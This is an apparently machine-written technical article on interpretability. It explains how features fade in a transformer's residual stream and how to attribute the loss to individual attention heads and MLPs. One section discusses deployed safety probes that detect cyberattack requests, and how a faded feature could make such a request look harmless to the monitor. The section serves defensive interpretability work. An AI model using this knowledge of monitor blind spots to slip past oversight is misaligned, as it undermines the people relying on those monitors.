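# Diagnosing why a feature disappears in a transformer by attributing its change in projection to individual components

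## What it means for a feature to disappear inside a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector (a long list of numbers), and updates those vectors through a stack of layers before predicting the next token. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, have found that the vectors at a given layer often carry recognisable properties of the input, called features, such as the language of a text or whether a request is harmful. A feature that is plain at one layer can be faint or absent ten layers later. Several different events inside the network can cause this loss, and the transformer's architecture lets researchers trace it to particular parts.

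### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one running vector at each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up, and every later part of the network adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

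Two kinds of component add to the stream, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$, it assigns a weight $a_{ij}$ to each position $j$ up to and including $i$, with the weights summing to one. It then adds $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$, where $x_j$ is the stream as the head reads it at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is the head's own learned matrix. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the activations of its neurons. It then adds a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation.

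Programmers usually implement a layer's heads as one block, stacking their results and multiplying by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into one piece per head gives exactly the same answer as a sum, so each head makes its own separate addition. The vector that one component adds at one position is its write. Between an early depth and a later one, leaving aside constant bias terms,

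$$x_{\text{late}} = x_{\text{early}} + w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n ,$$

with one $w$ for every head and MLP in between.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models normalise the residual stream vector before each attention block and each MLP. The usual operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation; a variant in models such as Llama 2 skips the subtraction. This rescales only the copy that goes into the component, not the stream itself. A component's input therefore reflects a feature's share of the whole stream more than its absolute size.

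### Reading a feature and testing its role

Much of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give a strong version in which each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large shared dictionary. The dictionary may hold many more vectors than the activation has dimensions, and then the vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another.

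A feature direction is a unit vector $u$ in the residual stream that researchers take to represent a property of the input. The projection of a residual stream vector $x$ onto $u$ is the dot product $x \cdot u$, which measures how far $x$ extends along that direction. Researchers often find $u$ by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as positive or negative sentiment, from stored activations. The probe learns a flat boundary between the two groups, and the unit vector perpendicular to it serves as $u$. The residual stream has become the standard place for probing, according to *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a system for running probes on live models.

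A good probe score shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract. It is not evidence that the model uses that information, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own probes. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by intervening on its internal computation. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, an average, or its output on another input, then rerun the rest of the model. In activation patching, they replace one internal activation with its value from a different run to test a causal claim about that activation. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise can push a model into states that never occur in normal operation, which can undermine the result.

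The two kinds of evidence can point to different layers, because a probe may read a feature best at one layer while later computation depends on it most at another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared them on Pythia, a family of open transformer language models, using sequences of nested brackets. Probe accuracy reached its ceiling of 98.8% by layer 11, but deleting a single direction did the most damage at layer 7, causing a drop of about 30 points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction.

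### A stream that only adds

Suppose a probe detects a feature clearly at layer 15 but only weakly at layer 25. Such drops are familiar but far from universal. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that information about which parts of a natural image are object and which are background peaks around the middle of the network, then drops in later layers in some models. Features within the same model can also follow different patterns. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, a probe for whether the answer is correct performed best mid-network, while a probe separating refusals from wrong answers kept improving up to the last block.

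Every component in a plain residual stream acts by addition, so a later layer cannot overwrite a feature as a program overwrites a variable, or multiply it by zero. "Addition can only accumulate", as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Deep Delta Learning*. To revise what an earlier layer wrote, a component has to estimate the current value and write the difference. If the projection is 3, erasing it takes a write of −3 along $u$, and if the projection is 5 on the next input, the component has to write −5.

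Zhang and colleagues built an architecture without this restriction, and it makes the contrast plain. In its simplest form it replaces the update $x + w$ with

$$x + \beta\,(v - k \cdot x)\,k ,$$

where $k$ is a unit direction that the layer computes, $v$ is a target value and $\beta$ is a gate between 0 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the old value along $k$ vanishes and the target takes its place, whatever the old value was. When they removed the erasing term from this version and kept everything else, validation loss (prediction error on unseen text, lower being better) rose from 2.848 to 2.861, slightly worse than the 2.854 of an ordinary transformer. That is one training run per configuration and the differences are small, but it fits the idea that networks benefit from clearing old content. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gets a similar ability from a separate scratchpad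 stream, where layers can remove stale content that would otherwise be "merely buried under later writes".

An ordinary transformer has neither device. The reading falls only if a component writes the opposite of the feature, components move the information elsewhere or enlarge the rest of the stream, or the component that should have supplied the feature does not write it.

### Cancellation, rotation, gating and attenuation

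A drawing with two axes is enough to tell these apart. The horizontal axis is the feature direction, and the vertical axis stands for everything else in the residual stream. Suppose two inputs differ only in the feature. The stream is at (3, 4) for the input with the feature and at (0, 4) for the input without it. A probe separates the two by the horizontal gap.

In cancellation, the projection falls because later components write against the feature direction. One of them adds (−3, 0) on the first input, which moves the stream to (0, 4), the same point as the second input, so no probe at that depth and position can separate the two. If the component had added only (−2.7, 0), the inputs would still differ by 0.3.

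In rotation, the information remains linearly readable, but along a different direction. Components add (−3, 3) on the first input and nothing on the second, so the points end at (0, 7) and (0, 4). The old probe now returns zero for both, but a new probe on the vertical axis separates them as well as the old one did before the rotation.

In gating, a component that normally writes the feature writes little or none of it on certain inputs. For example, the stream starts at (0, 4) and the component would normally move it to (3, 4), but it stays at (0, 4) even though the text has the property. No component has removed the feature. The reading is low compared with other inputs at the same depth, or with an earlier reading at another token position, from which a head should have carried the feature.

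In attenuation, the projection persists but shrinks relative to a growing residual stream. Later components add (0, 20) on both inputs, giving (3, 24) and (0, 24). The projection is still 3, but the normalised projection, which is the projection divided by the length of the whole vector, drops from 0.60 to about 0.12. The next component receives something close to this normalised value.

Cancellation and rotation both involve a negative write along $u$, so a falling projection alone is not enough to tell them apart. Several of the four mechanisms can also contribute to a single fall.

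### Recoverable or gone

The distinction matters to anyone who uses probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitors Google DeepMind has deployed on its Gemini models. The probes in the study read one fixed middle layer. A score above a threshold can trigger a safeguard, and otherwise the model goes on answering. If the relevant feature had faded by the layer a monitor reads, any of the four mechanisms could lead to the same low score, and the request would look harmless.

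The remedy depends on how the feature disappeared. After a rotation, retraining the probe at the same layer is enough. Attenuation also leaves the information in place, and a probe that allows for the new scale may recover it. A thorough cancellation leaves little to train on at that position, so the monitor has to read an earlier layer. For a gated feature, it may need to read a different position.

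A cancelled feature is gone in the practical sense that no reasonably simple reader can recover it from the last-token vector. In principle, that vector still determines the whole prompt and every feature of it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this. Billions of tests on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. The exceptions are contrived, such as two tokens with identical embeddings, or come from choices like quantisation (rounding numbers to save memory) that fall outside the proof. The two points that coincided in the drawing would therefore be slightly apart in a real model. Because the information is still there, raw mutual information, the textbook measure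 of how much one quantity reveals about another, cannot rank the layers of a deterministic network. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes this and uses a measure of usable information instead.

Whether a feature counts as gone depends on the method used to detect it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, to suppress one feature in their output. They measured how well the feature could be detected by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they froze the encoder, which does the compressing, the suppressed output scored 0.505, but restoring a single bias raised the score to 0.815, so the feature was still encoded. When they trained the encoder too, restoring the bias gave only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the compressed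 vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors still detected traces of the feature. These are toy networks with no residual stream, but the gap between what a linear probe detects and what remains is likely to matter in transformers too.

A feature that a linear probe can't read at one depth can also become readable again later. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), erasing the direction for an object's spatial extent from one block's output reduced the variance explained by a newly trained probe there from 90% to essentially none. Immediately after the next block's attention step, a probe explained 91%, almost exactly as in the unmodified model. The erasure had removed what a linear probe could extract at that depth but left information from which the next attention step could rebuild it.

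### From a conjecture to a method

The idea that some components clear the stream goes back to an argument about capacity in the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and these neurons communicate through the stream with just as many in later layers. Information stays in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it, so dimensions behave something like computer memory. Because this memory is scarce, Elhage and colleagues conjectured that certain heads and neurons do "memory management" by reading what other layers wrote and writing out its negative, which frees the space.

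Elhage and colleagues found hints in the weights that some components delete information, though they added that this might happen only in some cases. Some MLP neurons have output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, so they subtract along the direction that activates them. Some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and have a $W_{OV}$ with large negative eigenvalues, so they return certain directions with the sign reversed. The weights show what a component can remove, but measuring how much of a given feature it removes on a given input requires a score computed from the component's writes.

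Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributes to an output token's logit, the raw score the model assigns to it as a possible next token. These contributions can be separated because logits depend linearly on the final residual stream once the normalisation scale is fixed. The method is still in use. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that places digits in a grid, and finds heads that lower the logits of digits already present in their own rows or columns. The method relies on what each component writes to the stream surviving to the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) challenged this assumption with the first concrete demonstration of heads erasing another head's output.

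The same arithmetic works for any direction, not only a token's. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied it to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. They split each feature's activation into one term per head within a single layer, and named this direct feature attribution, by analogy with the logit version. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) scores heads in earlier layers against a later feature in much the same way, using the dot product between the head's output and the vector that reads the feature. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used a related gradient-based method to find heads behind spatial features such as "on top of". Its layer scores average absolute values, which suits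 a search for whatever influences a feature. Diagnosing why a feature disappeared requires keeping the sign, because it distinguishes writers, which add to the projection, from cancellers, which subtract from it.

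## Choosing a direction and adding up the writes

Direct feature attribution scores a component by the dot product of its write with the feature direction. The scores form a ledger (a list of signed terms, one per component) that sums exactly to the change in the projection for any direction, even a random one. A correct sum is therefore no evidence of a good direction, so the researcher has to exercise most of the judgement in choosing the direction, before computing the scores.

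### Where the direction comes from

The most obvious source of the direction $u$ is the weights of a linear probe. Many training scripts rescale every coordinate of the stored activations before fitting the probe. The weights then apply to the rescaled vectors, so the researcher has to undo the rescaling before taking dot products with raw writes.

The difference of class means needs no training. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, average the residual stream over inputs that have a property and subtract the average over inputs that lack it. When no natural set of negative inputs exists, they drop the second average. This is risky for tracking a single feature, because the result also contains whatever the positive inputs share with all other inputs.

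A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature. As Makelov and colleagues explain, it uses the encoder vector to compute how active the feature is and adds the decoder vector, which has unit length, to its reconstruction. Su and colleagues use the decoder vector as the feature's direction, while Kissane and colleagues use the encoder vector.

### Reading directions and writing directions

The disagreement over sparse autoencoders reflects a more general distinction between a feature's writing direction and its reading direction. The stream moves along the writing direction when the feature is present, while the reading direction is the one that best recovers the feature's value from the stream.

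A probe's weights are a reading direction. They are trained to separate labelled examples, so they give little weight to directions that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose a feature adds (1, 1) to the stream, while text length causes large variation in the second coordinate, equally in both classes. A good probe reads along (1, 0), but the difference of class means still points along (1, 1). If a later MLP writes (0, −3), the projection onto the unit mean difference falls by about 2.1, while the probe's reading does not change.

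Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma$ describes how the examples vary within each class. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction turns away from the noisy axes, as the probe does in the example. They used each direction to detect a concept and also to steer, which means adding the direction to the stream to change what the model does.

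For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did when both disturbed unrelated text equally. On sentiment, the two steered about equally well, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely to using different texts for probing and steering.

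The method used to compute a direction does not reliably show whether it will work better for separating classes or for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a direction computed from class means separated the classes better than any other candidate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its best steering score was 0.156, compared with 0.530 for the average of four probes.

In theory the two directions can be almost unrelated. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that every feature's writing and reading vectors can be nearly orthogonal while linear readout still works, provided only a few features are active at once. Their construction gives each feature $i$ its own unit vector $c_i$ and adds two shared unit vectors, $p$ and $q$. All of these are nearly at right angles to one another. The writing and reading vectors are

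$$s_i = c_i + \lambda p, \qquad t_i = c_i + \lambda q .$$

The dot product $s_i \cdot t_i$ is close to 1, because only the $c_i$ parts overlap, and $s_j \cdot t_i$ is close to 0 when $j \neq i$, so each reading vector picks out its own feature. But the cosine between $s_i$ and $t_i$ is only about $1/(1+\lambda^2)$, or 0.1 when $\lambda = 3$.

This geometry can make an attribution misleading. Suppose $\lambda = 3$, and one component writes one unit of feature $i$ while another writes an unrelated feature. Along the unit reading direction, the first scores about 0.32 and the second about 0. Along the unit writing direction, they score about 3.16 and 2.85. The terms sum to the total change in projection along either direction, but using the writing direction assigns large terms to components unrelated to the feature, because all the writing vectors share $p$.

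Garg and colleagues show that such arrangements can exist, but they don't find them in a trained model. They also prove that if feature values lie between −1 and 1, no reading or writing vector is longer than $\gamma$, and readout errors stay below $\epsilon$, then the cosine between a feature's reading and writing vectors is at least $(1-\epsilon)/\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 1.2$ and tiny errors, this bound is about 0.69. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that real models fall between the two extremes, with a gap large enough to matter for some concepts.

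When a probe's reading of a feature has faded, the probe's own weights are the natural choice for $u$, since they define the drop to be explained. It is also worth computing each component's contribution along the mean difference or the decoder vector, which takes little extra compute. If a component scores −5 along the probe direction and near 0 along the second direction, it may have changed what the probe picks up without removing much of the feature. The two sets of contributions should differ most when the cosine between the directions is low, which takes one line of code to check.

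### Depth, position and baseline

The writes add up to the change in projection only if the projections at the earlier and later depths use the same direction. If the researcher re-estimates the direction at the later depth, part of any change comes from the new direction and not from the writes.

Su and colleagues report that the usual choice is the last token in the final layer, sometimes after a sweep. This suits a feature that survives to the output, but if the feature disappears on the way, it makes more sense to estimate $u$ at an earlier depth where the reading is still strong. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance at about 44% of the way through each model. In a later sweep over ten depths, that layer's average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's. They also read the last token, which separated the classes better than taking the maximum over all tokens.

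A ledger covers one token position. Suppose a negation feature first appears at the word "not" and the probe is applied at the full stop that ends the sentence. The ledger for the full stop includes the heads that copied the feature there, but not the components that later erased it at the position of "not".

The zero point of a projection is arbitrary, because the stream has a constant part whose dot product with $u$ can be far from zero even when the feature is absent. To correct for this, we run the model on a set of feature-absent inputs and subtract the average projection at each depth and the average score of each component. The corrected scores still add up to the corrected projection, because we subtract the same averages from both sides of the sum. Constant bias terms drop out, since they are the same on every input.

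The best baseline inputs differ from the target only in the feature, such as the same review with one word changed from praise to complaint. Matching the inputs this way also protects against the shared vector $p$ in the construction above, because if the unrelated features are equally active on both inputs, the contributions along $u$ from the components that write them cancel in the subtraction.

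### The identity and the procedure

Let $x_l$ be the residual stream at the chosen position after layer $l$. Each layer adds the writes $w_{l,h}$ of its $H$ heads, the write $m_l$ of its MLP, and a constant $c_l$ that collects the biases:

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_{l,h} + m_l + c_l .$$

Applying this from layer $a+1$ up to layer $b$ gives $x_b - x_a$ as the sum of everything added in between. The dot product with $u$ distributes over a sum, so

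$$u\cdot x_b - u\cdot x_a \;=\; \sum_{l=a+1}^{b}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} u\cdot w_{l,h} \;+\; u\cdot m_l \;+\; u\cdot c_l\Big).$$

The derivation uses no approximation. Heads and MLPs are nonlinear and their inputs are normalised, but both operations act before a component's output reaches the stream. The terms therefore add up exactly, though a component's term need not equal the change that follows from removing that component.

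Between layers 15 and 25 of a model with 32 heads per layer, the formula has 330 terms for heads and MLPs. Computing them takes one forward pass per input:

1. Fix the unit vector $u$, the depths $a$ and $b$, the token position, the inputs with the feature and the baseline inputs.
2. Run the model and store the raw stream at $a$ and $b$. Store each head's result before the output matrix, and each MLP's output.
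3. Multiply each head's result by its own slice of the output matrix to get its write. Keep biases as separate entries.
4. Take the dot product of every write with $u$.
5. Add all the terms and compare the total with the measured change, $u \cdot x_b - u \cdot x_a$.
6. Subtract each component's average score on the baseline inputs, then sort the results and keep their signs.

The fifth step is a check, and its two numbers should agree up to rounding error. A larger gap usually means that the code dropped a bias, read the wrong token, or stored the stream after a normalisation instead of before it. Rounding can also produce a noticeable gap, because many open models run in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rerunning in 32-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding caused the gap.

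Suppose the projection on one input with the feature is 8 at the earlier depth and 2 at the later one. Inputs without the feature project to 0 at both depths, so these values need no correction. Three heads and two MLPs lie between the two depths, and the biases contribute nothing.

| Component | Projection of its write onto $u$ |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | −5 |
| Head 2 | +1 |
| Head 3 | 0 |
| MLP 1 | −2 |
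| MLP 2 | 0 |
| Sum of terms | −6 |
| Measured change (2 − 8) | −6 |

The writes add up to the feature's net loss of 6 units. Head 1 and MLP 1 together wrote 7 units against the feature, and head 2 wrote 1 unit in its favour. Meanwhile, the norm (length) of the whole stream rose from 40 to 80. The table doesn't show this growth, but it halves whatever projection is left once a later component normalises its input. Head 3's zero in the table could mean that it wrote a large vector at right angles to $u$ or that it wrote hardly anything.

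The terms add up because they are dot products. Su and colleagues instead rank heads by the cosine between write and direction, averaged over inputs. The cosine ignores size, so a tiny write pointing exactly along $u$ outranks a large one at an angle, and the scores do not sum to any measured change. They also keep only the highest-scoring heads, which excludes cancellers.

Su and colleagues' method works well for finding writers. It picked out five heads, all in the later layers, for a "French" feature in Gemma-2-2B. When they reversed the sign of those heads' writes, the share of French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85% to under 2%.

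### Splitting a head by source and an MLP by neuron

A single entry such as head 1's −5 can be broken down further. Taking the dot product of $u$ with the head's weighted sum over positions gives

$$u \cdot w = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\big(u \cdot v_j\big), \qquad v_j = x_j W_{OV},$$

with the attention weights $a_{ij}$ and the head's inputs $x_j$ as before. The vector $v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended to position $j$ alone. Suppose the head gives weight 0.8 to a position where $u \cdot v_j$ is −6, and weight 0.2 to another where it is −1. The two contribute −4.8 and −0.2, which makes −5. The split locates the text that triggered the write. It also separates how much the head attended from what it found there.

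Kissane and colleagues called this direct feature attribution by source position. Their formula differs slightly because their autoencoders read the concatenated head outputs before the output matrix, but the arithmetic is the same. They treat the attention weights as fixed, although these also depend on the text. By also fixing the normalisation scales, they can divide each source position's share among the earlier components that wrote to it. Their tool does this recursively through the attention layers of GPT-2 Small. It stops at MLPs because their nonlinearity prevents the same linear split between input and output.

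Some newer attention designs limit how finely a layer's write can be split by source position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes attention layers that compress the stored entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. In these layers, the split can separate only groups of tokens, except within a small window where entries stay uncompressed.

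An MLP's write splits by neuron. With $g_n$ for the activation of neuron $n$ and $d_n$ for its fixed vector,

$$u \cdot m = \sum_n g_n\,(u \cdot d_n).$$

The second factor depends only on the weights, so a researcher can list in advance which neurons can write against a feature, then check which of them were active on a given input. A neuron with activation 4 and $u \cdot d_n = -0.4$ accounts for −1.6 of MLP 1's −2. The formula also covers the gated MLPs common in current models, where each neuron's activation is a product of two numbers and therefore still a single scalar. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Each neuron's term is then multiplied by the router's weight for its expert, and experts that the router doesn't select contribute zero.

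### A ledger from a trained model

The terms in a published breakdown do not always add up exactly to the total. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. The prompt mentions an unchecked source and stops just before naming the next action. The model's logit for "verify" is 4.31 higher than its logit for "assume". Up to scale, this margin is also a projection, because it is the dot product of the final normalised state with the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. The paper splits the margin into one term for the embedding and one for each layer, and these terms add up to 0.04 logits more than the exact margin, an error of about 1%.

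The paper does not explain the gap, but rounding is a likely cause. A logit ledger has to pass through the final normalisation, and He and colleagues hold the normalisation's denominator fixed. With the denominator at its measured value, the terms would add up to the margin exactly if there were no rounding. The gap is too small to affect the main entries, but it limits how small an entry can be interpreted, since a term of 0.03 is smaller than the gap. The paper's figure leaves entries below 0.05 blank.

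A layer with a small net contribution can still contain large opposing writes. In the same ledger, the last layer contributes only 0.7 logits. When He and colleagues split that entry by features of the output vectors, those related to verifying and checking added 3.5 logits in favour of "verify", and others, including features for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of that. Such cancellation is a good reason to split entries by head before concluding that a layer did little.

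### Architectures where the plain sum changes

In most transformers, each layer runs attention first, and the MLP reads the result. Some models, including the Pythia models used in the bracket experiment, run the two in parallel from the same input. Both still write to the stream, so their writes are added up the same way. However, there is no point between them at which to measure the projection, and an MLP cannot respond to heads in its own layer.

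Other models normalise a block's output before adding it. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do this, as does OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. If the heads' raw outputs are $y_1, \dots, y_H$ and their sum has root-mean-square size $\rho$, the write of head $h$ is

$$w_h = g \odot \frac{y_h}{\rho},$$

where $g$ is a learned scale for each coordinate and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The ledger closes again once the code applies $g$ and the measured $\rho$ to every head. But $\rho$ depends on all the heads together. If one head's output grows, the recorded writes of the others can shrink although nothing about those heads has changed.

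Hyper-connections depart further from the plain sum by replacing the single stream with several parallel ones. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the update as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where the rows of $X_l$ are the streams and $F_l$ is an attention or MLP block. The weights $A_l$ blend the streams into the block's input, $C_l$ distributes its output across them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. All three depend on the input. Content written early therefore passes through every later mixing matrix, and a block at depth $b$ sees the output of block $l$ multiplied by the number

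$$A_b\,B_{b-1}\cdots B_{l+1}\,C_l .$$

All the entries of these matrices are non-negative, so mixing can weaken a write but never reverse its sign. The columns of each $B_l$ also sum to 1 (very nearly, since an iterative procedure enforces this). Mixing therefore leaves the total of all the streams unchanged, and the plain identity holds for that total if each block's write is multiplied by the sum of the entries in $C_l$. However, the total does not determine the blend of streams that any particular block reads.

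*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams. In the second half of the network, the streams hardly mix. Switching off the mixing there raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, compared with 41% in the first half. Replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by just 0.2%, so one fixed set of matrices may be accurate enough for adding up the writes.

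Their results also suggest that a probe attached to one stream could miss a feature in another. A typical block concentrates on about two of the four streams. Streams 0 and 1 dominate most blocks in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 dominate most in the second.

Attention residuals abandon the running total altogether. An ordinary stream includes every earlier output with a fixed coefficient of 1, as *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. Here each block instead reads a weighted average of the earlier outputs $o_i$, with weights that sum to 1. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each reading site $t$ has a learned query vector, and the weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ depends on how well that query matches the normalised output $o_i$. The change in projection between an earlier site $s$ and a later site $t$ is then

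$$\sum_i \big(\alpha_{t,i} - \alpha_{s,i}\big)\,\big(u \cdot o_i\big),$$

with $\alpha_{s,i} = 0$ for outputs that did not yet exist at $s$. Suppose one early output has a projection of 8. If site $s$ gives it a weight of 0.5 and site $t$ a weight of 0.1, its contribution falls from 4 to 0.8 without any component writing against the feature. The output itself is intact, and a later block can bring the feature back by raising the weight. For these models the ledger needs two columns, one for what each component wrote and one for how the weight on it changed.

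At least two recent open models work this way. The announcement of Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, lists attention residuals as one of the model's two main architectural changes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a version with lower overhead that groups the layers into blocks of four. Outputs within a block are still simply added together, so the plain identity holds for each block's partial sum. The reweighting applies to the finished blocks.

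Models in the same family can use different rules. Moonshot's released Kimi Linear checkpoint uses ordinary addition, according to Raschka's *attention residuals*, but the lab later trained an experimental version of the same architecture with attention residuals. Code that assumes the wrong rule will usually fail the closing check by far more than rounding error.

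## Attenuation as the residual stream grows

The component scores in the running example explain the fall in the raw projection from 8 to 2, but not the effect of the stream's norm doubling from 40 to 80. Even if no component had written along $u$, the next block would have received the feature at half its earlier strength.

### The normalised projection

Most current models use RMSNorm, the variant of LayerNorm that skips the mean subtraction. It divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates, which equals $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ when the stream has $d$ dimensions. The projection of the result onto $u$ is

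$$u\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) \;=\; \sqrt{d}\;\frac{u\cdot x}{\|x\|} \;=\; \sqrt{d}\;q ,$$

where $q$ is the normalised projection. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is the same at every layer (64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions), so it drops out of any comparison between depths. For a model with LayerNorm, the mean has to come off the stream first, and both the projection and the norm then refer to the centred vector.

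The value of $q$ is only close to what a block receives, because each block also multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that these gains probably cause the large outputs of later layers, since regularisation keeps the other weights small. A uniformly larger gain restores a faded feature to its old strength at the block's input, but it amplifies everything else by the same factor. Some designs shrink the input instead. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$, so late blocks receive a value even smaller than $q$.

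The norm should come from the same token as the projection, not from an average over the prompt. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports a 310-fold norm spike at the first token position in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. Such spikes dominate any statistic pooled across tokens. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures how much norms vary three quarters of the way through several models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation was 8% of the mean across the last tokens of different prompts, but 140% across all prompt tokens.

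### Two ways to split the fall

In the running example, $q$ fell from $8/40 = 0.20$ to $2/80 = 0.025$, a factor of eight. The raw projection shrank by a factor of four and the norm grew by a factor of two. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

$$\ln 8 = \ln 4 + \ln 2 .$$

Since $\ln 4$ is twice $\ln 2$, raw loss accounts for two thirds of the fall and norm growth for one third.

It is also possible to split the drop of 0.175 itself, but then the answer depends on which change comes first. If the projection falls while the norm is still 40, $q$ drops by 0.15, and the later doubling of the norm takes away only 0.025. If the norm doubles first, that costs 0.10, and the raw loss costs 0.075. Averaging the two orders gives the midpoint formula. With $p$ for the raw projection, $N$ for the norm, and $a$ and $b$ for the earlier and later depths,

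$$q_b - q_a \;=\; (p_b-p_a)\,\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{N_a}+\frac{1}{N_b}\Big) \;+\; \frac{p_a+p_b}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{N_b}-\frac{1}{N_a}\Big).$$

The raw part is $-6 \times 0.01875 = -0.1125$, or 64% of the total change, and the norm part is $5 \times (-0.0125) = -0.0625$, or 36%. This split is the two-factor case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

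Both splits are exact. They differ because every halving has the same size on a logarithmic scale, while in the midpoint formula the halving from 0.20 to 0.10 is four times as large as the one from 0.05 to 0.025. The logarithm suits questions about factors, such as how much a reader would have to increase its gain. The midpoint formula is easier to combine with component scores because it stays in the units of $q$.

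The logarithm fails when the projection changes sign. If the later projection were −2 instead of 2, its logarithm would not exist, but the midpoint formula would still give −0.1875 for the raw part and −0.0375 for the norm part. The logarithm is also misleading when a projection is near zero. If the projection falls from 8 to 0.01, the logarithm attributes 91% of the drop to raw loss, compared with 75% by the midpoint formula, and a rounding error in the 0.01 would noticeably change the 91%. Baseline correction can also produce small or negative values, so the midpoint formula is the safer default.

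### Which components enlarge the stream

The norm growth has its own ledger. The squared norm rose from 1,600 to 6,400, and this rise of 4,800 splits exactly among the writes:

$$\|x_b\|^2-\|x_a\|^2 \;=\; (x_b-x_a)\cdot(x_b+x_a) \;=\; \sum_i w_i\cdot(x_a+x_b).$$

Each component's term is the dot product of its write with the sum of the early and late streams. Constant biases get a term of their own. Expanding the late stream shows what goes into each term:

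$$w_i\cdot(x_a+x_b) \;=\; 2\,w_i\cdot x_a \;+\; \|w_i\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} w_i\cdot w_j .$$

The squared length $\|w_i\|^2$ is positive for any nonzero write, so a component enlarges the stream even if its write is at right angles to everything else in it. When two writes overlap, each gets half of the overlap's effect, so the scores don't depend on which component ran first.

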